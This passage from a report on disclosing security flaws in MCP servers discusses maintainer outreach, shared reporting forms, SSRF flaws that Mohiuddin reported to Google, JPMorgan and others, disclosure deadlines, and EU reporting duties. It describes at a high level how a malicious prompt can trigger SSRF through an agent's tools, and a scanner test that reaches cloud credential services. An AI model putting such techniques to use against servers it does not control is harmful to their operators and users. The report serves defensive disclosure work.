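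A researcher who has filed a private report but can't reach the right maintainer can ask the project's Security Interest Group for help. According to the Model Context Protocol page on the group, anyone can join its Discord channel, and the group posts its meeting notes on GitHub. The researcher should therefore ask for a contact without describing the flaw.

### When nobody can or will fix it

Many MCP servers have a single maintainer, who may have moved on. A researcher who gets no answer can work through other options:

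1. Look for a private address in the security policy, the package listing and the maintainer's other projects.
2. Open a public issue that only asks for a private contact.
3. Ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports about any organisation's systems.
4. If the server is online, warn the hosting company or the service whose credentials it holds. Either can cut off access without repairing the code.
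5. Publish a warning that tells users how to protect themselves, with as little technical detail as that requires.

Publishing a flaw can be right even if no fix will ever exist. IONIX's *CVE-2026-65317* describes a critical flaw in Verba, a document-search application that isn't an MCP server. The database company Weaviate had archived the project in June 2026, so no patch was available. Keeping the flaw secret would not have led to a fix, and users needed the warning to know to take their copies offline.

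Even a published warning can be hard to use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7158* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in a small MCP server, and an exploit for it is public. The project doesn't number its releases, so users can't use a version number to check whether their copy is affected.

A vendor may also reply that the behaviour is intended and decline to fix it. Waiting for a fix is then pointless, although other companies may still need time to protect their own products. If the vendor instead closes the report as a duplicate, it already knows about the flaw but may not have fixed it, so the researcher should ask when the fix is due before publishing. In *MCP Security Research*, Billieres describes reporting an SSRF flaw in the official kits to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate. Billieres then published the full technical details.

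### One report for several recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know these systems existed.

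The project builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, citing its finding that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. It also uses the paper's broad definition of a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Tool poisoning fits this definition even if every company involved thinks its own component is working as intended.

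FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, with six required fields. The first answers determine which other questions appear, and the reporter can send the same machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter had accessed it, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. For an MCP flaw, they would also need to know the host, the server's version and whether the server was local or remote.

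With a shared form, a researcher could send one report to a model provider, a host maker and a coordinator instead of writing it again for each. But the partners that Longpre and colleagues list are large organisations, so the researcher would still have to find the hobbyist who wrote the server. The recipients could also still disagree about who should fix the flaw.

### Mohiuddin's reports to five organisations

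In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who wrote the draft that cites the public SSRF issues, announced that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws he had reported in their MCP servers. In each case, the server took an address or part of one from an agent and sent a request without checking where it led. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes the cases:

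| Organisation | Flaw or fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A database toolbox followed redirects without checking the destination | Google's advisory and the official CVE record |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two tools in a documentation-search server fetched any address; the other used an approved list | Mohiuddin's account, including that the bank confirmed the flaw |
| Weaviate | The company restricted a module's settings to Google's own addresses | Mohiuddin's account |
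| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The official server for France's open-data platform fetched addresses that others supplied | Mohiuddin's account |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Mohiuddin's account |

MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the CVE record that Google supplied, credits Mohiuddin as the finder. It covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and confirms that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) had no separate assessment by the US vulnerability database. Neither Google nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded any exploitation.

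The other four cases are plausible, but Mohiuddin is the only source for them. It would be especially useful to confirm his report that JPMorgan adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller. If he is right, the bank's developers introduced the flaw themselves.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. He now considers the prediction confirmed. The five cases suggest that unrelated teams do make it, but estimating how often would depend on how many servers he checked. SSRF is also common in ordinary web software. MCP probably makes it more likely by encouraging developers to build tools that accept addresses from a model, but showing this would require a comparison with similar software that doesn't use MCP.

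### Should users know that a flaw is still open?

Mohiuddin also says five US federal MCP servers still have open findings, including one for Veterans Affairs claims. "Open" could mean that an agency has confirmed a flaw and is working on it, that it disputes the finding, or that it hasn't answered. The risks to people whose data the servers handle are very different in each case.

Announcing an unfixed flaw can help users who have a choice of server. A company might disconnect a server until its owner responds, and publicity may persuade a slow owner to act. But the announcement gives veterans little they can use, because they can't choose which server an agency runs and may not know that their claims pass through one.

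Attackers can more easily use a disclosure that names the server and a researcher known for finding SSRF. Those names suggest where to look and what to try first, even if the open findings turn out to be of another type. CISA judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the Google flaw. With capable AI agents, attackers also need less detail.

Mohiuddin could have published the number of open findings without naming any server, and asked CISA or CERT/CC to press the agencies. That would have kept much of the public pressure and given attackers less help. Naming a server is easier to defend once its owner has missed a clear deadline, especially if users can do something to protect themselves.

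### Does a 90-day deadline suit MCP?

Many researchers publish a flaw after 90 days even if the vendor has no fix, a practice that Google's Project Zero team made popular. The deadline stops a vendor from delaying forever, and because it is fixed, the two sides don't have to argue about each case. It works best for a company that has security staff and ships regular updates.

Ninety days is often too long to wait before publishing a flaw in a hosted MCP server, because the operator can fix it for every user at once. Smithery did so within two days of GitGuardian's report. Many servers don't last 90 days, and a large share of those Padilla found disappeared within days. Even then, the flaw may return if the owner starts the same code again at another address.

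A flaw in the specification can need more than 90 days, since the maintainers have to agree on a change before the developers of kits, hosts and servers can adopt it. In the simpler case of Google's toolbox, the company reserved a CVE number on 3 July and published the record four weeks later, on 31 July. The record doesn't include the date of Mohiuddin's report, so the whole process may have taken longer.

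Flaws in volunteer-run servers are the hardest case. A maintainer with a full-time job may need several weekends to repair a server and test the result, and a threat to publish can feel like a demand for unpaid work. But users face the same risk whether or not the maintainer is paid. A researcher can send a patch with the report, ask for a reply within about two weeks, and extend the deadline as long as the work continues. If attackers are already using the flaw, users need a warning immediately, even before the agreed publication date.

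### How much detail, and which tools?

Technical details help defenders as well as attackers. Operators can use them to test their own servers, and other researchers can use them to check whether a claimed flaw is real and to find incomplete fixes. OffSeq's *GHSA-g84h-j7jj-x32p* describes an MCP server for open-data portals that needed a second SSRF fix because its list of blocked names missed other names for the machine it ran on. Mohiuddin's draft recommends checking the IP address when the server connects instead, which would catch such aliases.

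Secrecy also loses much of its value once a fix for open-source software is public, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. The CVE record for Google's flaw lists the faulty file and links to the fix. The strongest reason to withhold detail is therefore that no fix exists yet, or that most users haven't had time to install it. Publishing a ready-made exploit is harder to justify than publishing an explanation, because the exploit saves attackers work, while most defenders need to know only which versions are affected and how to fix them.

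Scanners raise a further problem because people can run the same program on their own server or on thousands of servers belonging to strangers. Mohiuddin has released mcp-safeguard, an open-source scanner that tests running servers from the outside. Developers can set it to run whenever they change their code. But one of its SSRF tests tries to make the server contact the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Running that test on someone else's server raises the same objection as Padilla's test did.

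Mohiuddin's draft reports results only from test servers built to contain the flaws, and leaves validation on production systems to future work. That was a considerate way to develop the scanner, but nobody knows how many false alarms it raises on real servers. Each false alarm could become a mistaken report to a volunteer. The makers of such tools could reduce both problems by requiring users to prove that they control a server before running the more intrusive tests. People could remove this check from open-source code, but the check would still prevent careless use.

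### Reporting duties in the European Union

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The duty covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

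| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | One month |

Manufacturers submit each report once, through a single platform, to the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national response team. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the reporting duty also covers products already on the EU market. According to TechTarget, the duty excludes routine bugs and flaws that the manufacturer patched before anyone exploited them. Most of the MCP flaws researchers report, including Google's, would therefore not trigger it.

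ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) names only two groups that must report under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers have the full duty, while open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects over the long term, must report only as far as they take part in development. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page is therefore too broad when it states that "all entities" must now report. A company that sells an AI application in the EU is very likely a manufacturer, and the foundation that holds MCP might count as a steward. A volunteer who publishes a free server outside any business generally has no duty to report, and neither does a researcher who finds a flaw. Sorena, a compliance vendor, notes that the Act also provides for voluntary reports and for notices to users.

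Attackers have already exploited at least one flaw in MCP software. According to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026), CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, which routes requests to different language models, to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 2 September. The EU reporting duty began nine days later. If attackers exploited a flaw in an official MCP kit today, every manufacturer whose product contained the flaw might have to report it, and the authorities could receive dozens of reports about the same flaw.

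The 24-hour deadline means that authorities often learn of a flaw before a fix exists. They can warn other countries and help coordinate a response, but their records become valuable to attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the register of these flaws "an extraordinary target". The delegated act lets authorities delay disclosure, which keeps the details within a smaller group but can leave people who could protect their users without a warning.
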